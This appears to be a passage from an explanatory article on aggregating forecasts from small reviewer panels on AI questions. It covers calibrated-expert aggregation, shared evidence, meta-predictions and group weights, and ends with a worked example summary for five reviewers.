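Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, assume only that each expert is calibrated. In their example, a season has three equal parts. One forecaster gives a one-third chance of rain on each day of the first and middle parts and a two-thirds chance in the last. Another gives a two-thirds chance in the first part and a one-third chance in the middle and last. If both are calibrated, it rains on two thirds of the days in the first and last parts and never in the middle. Averaging their forecasts would still give a one-third chance of rain in the middle part.

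The organiser detects shared sources by comparing the experts' forecasts over many days. Guo and colleagues' method can do this without data on the actual weather, but it needs a long series of similar forecasts from calibrated experts, and a panel forecasting a single AI milestone has neither.

Chen and colleagues have a rule for two experts with separate evidence and a good guarantee for pairs where one expert knows everything the other knows. Most pairs of AI reviewers fit neither case, because they share some evidence and each have some of their own.

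### What five to ten reviewers can use

A small panel on long-range AI questions has no outcomes from which to estimate an extremizing factor or a model of dependence, but it can still use a source audit and group weights. Meta-predictions are also worth collecting because they take only a few minutes. However, the experiments on them used much larger crowds and questions with known answers, so the organiser should treat the pivot only as a sign of which way the average may be wrong.

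No correction removes an error that every reviewer makes. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* gives an example from the Buenos Aires experiment described earlier. The crowd's average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344 metres, close to the true 324, but its average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, when there were actually 134. Stafford suggests that people counted the famous emperors they could remember. Meta-predictions would probably not have helped, since people who believe there were about 20 emperors have no reason to expect others to say more.

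The organiser should choose any correction in advance, along with the aggregation rule. Suppose reviewers A to E give forecasts that average 46% and meta-predictions that average 52%. The minimal pivot then gives 40%, group weights give 37%, and extremizing gives 39% or 54%, depending on the prior.

The plain average should remain the headline, because it needs the fewest assumptions. Beside it, the organiser should publish:

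- every reviewer's answer and reasons
- the table of reviewers and sources, with the average when reviewers set aside the most widely shared source
- the average with group weights, and the error correlations behind it
- the assumed range for the effective number of reviewers
- the average meta-prediction and the minimal pivot, if the organiser asked for meta-predictions
- any important assumption that all the reviewers made and nobody has tested.

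For reviewers A to E, the summary could read:

The five reviewers answered 15%, 30%, 55%, 60% and 70%, for an equal-weight average of 46%. Four of them relied on data from inside Anthropic, and they estimate that the average would be 33% without those data. If we assume those four make similar errors (a correlation of 0.7) and give them less weight, the average is 37%. The reviewers expected one another to say 52% on average, which also suggests 46% may be too high. We assume the panel is worth between 1.2 and 1.9 independent reviewers. None of these figures corrects for a mistake that all five reviewers made.
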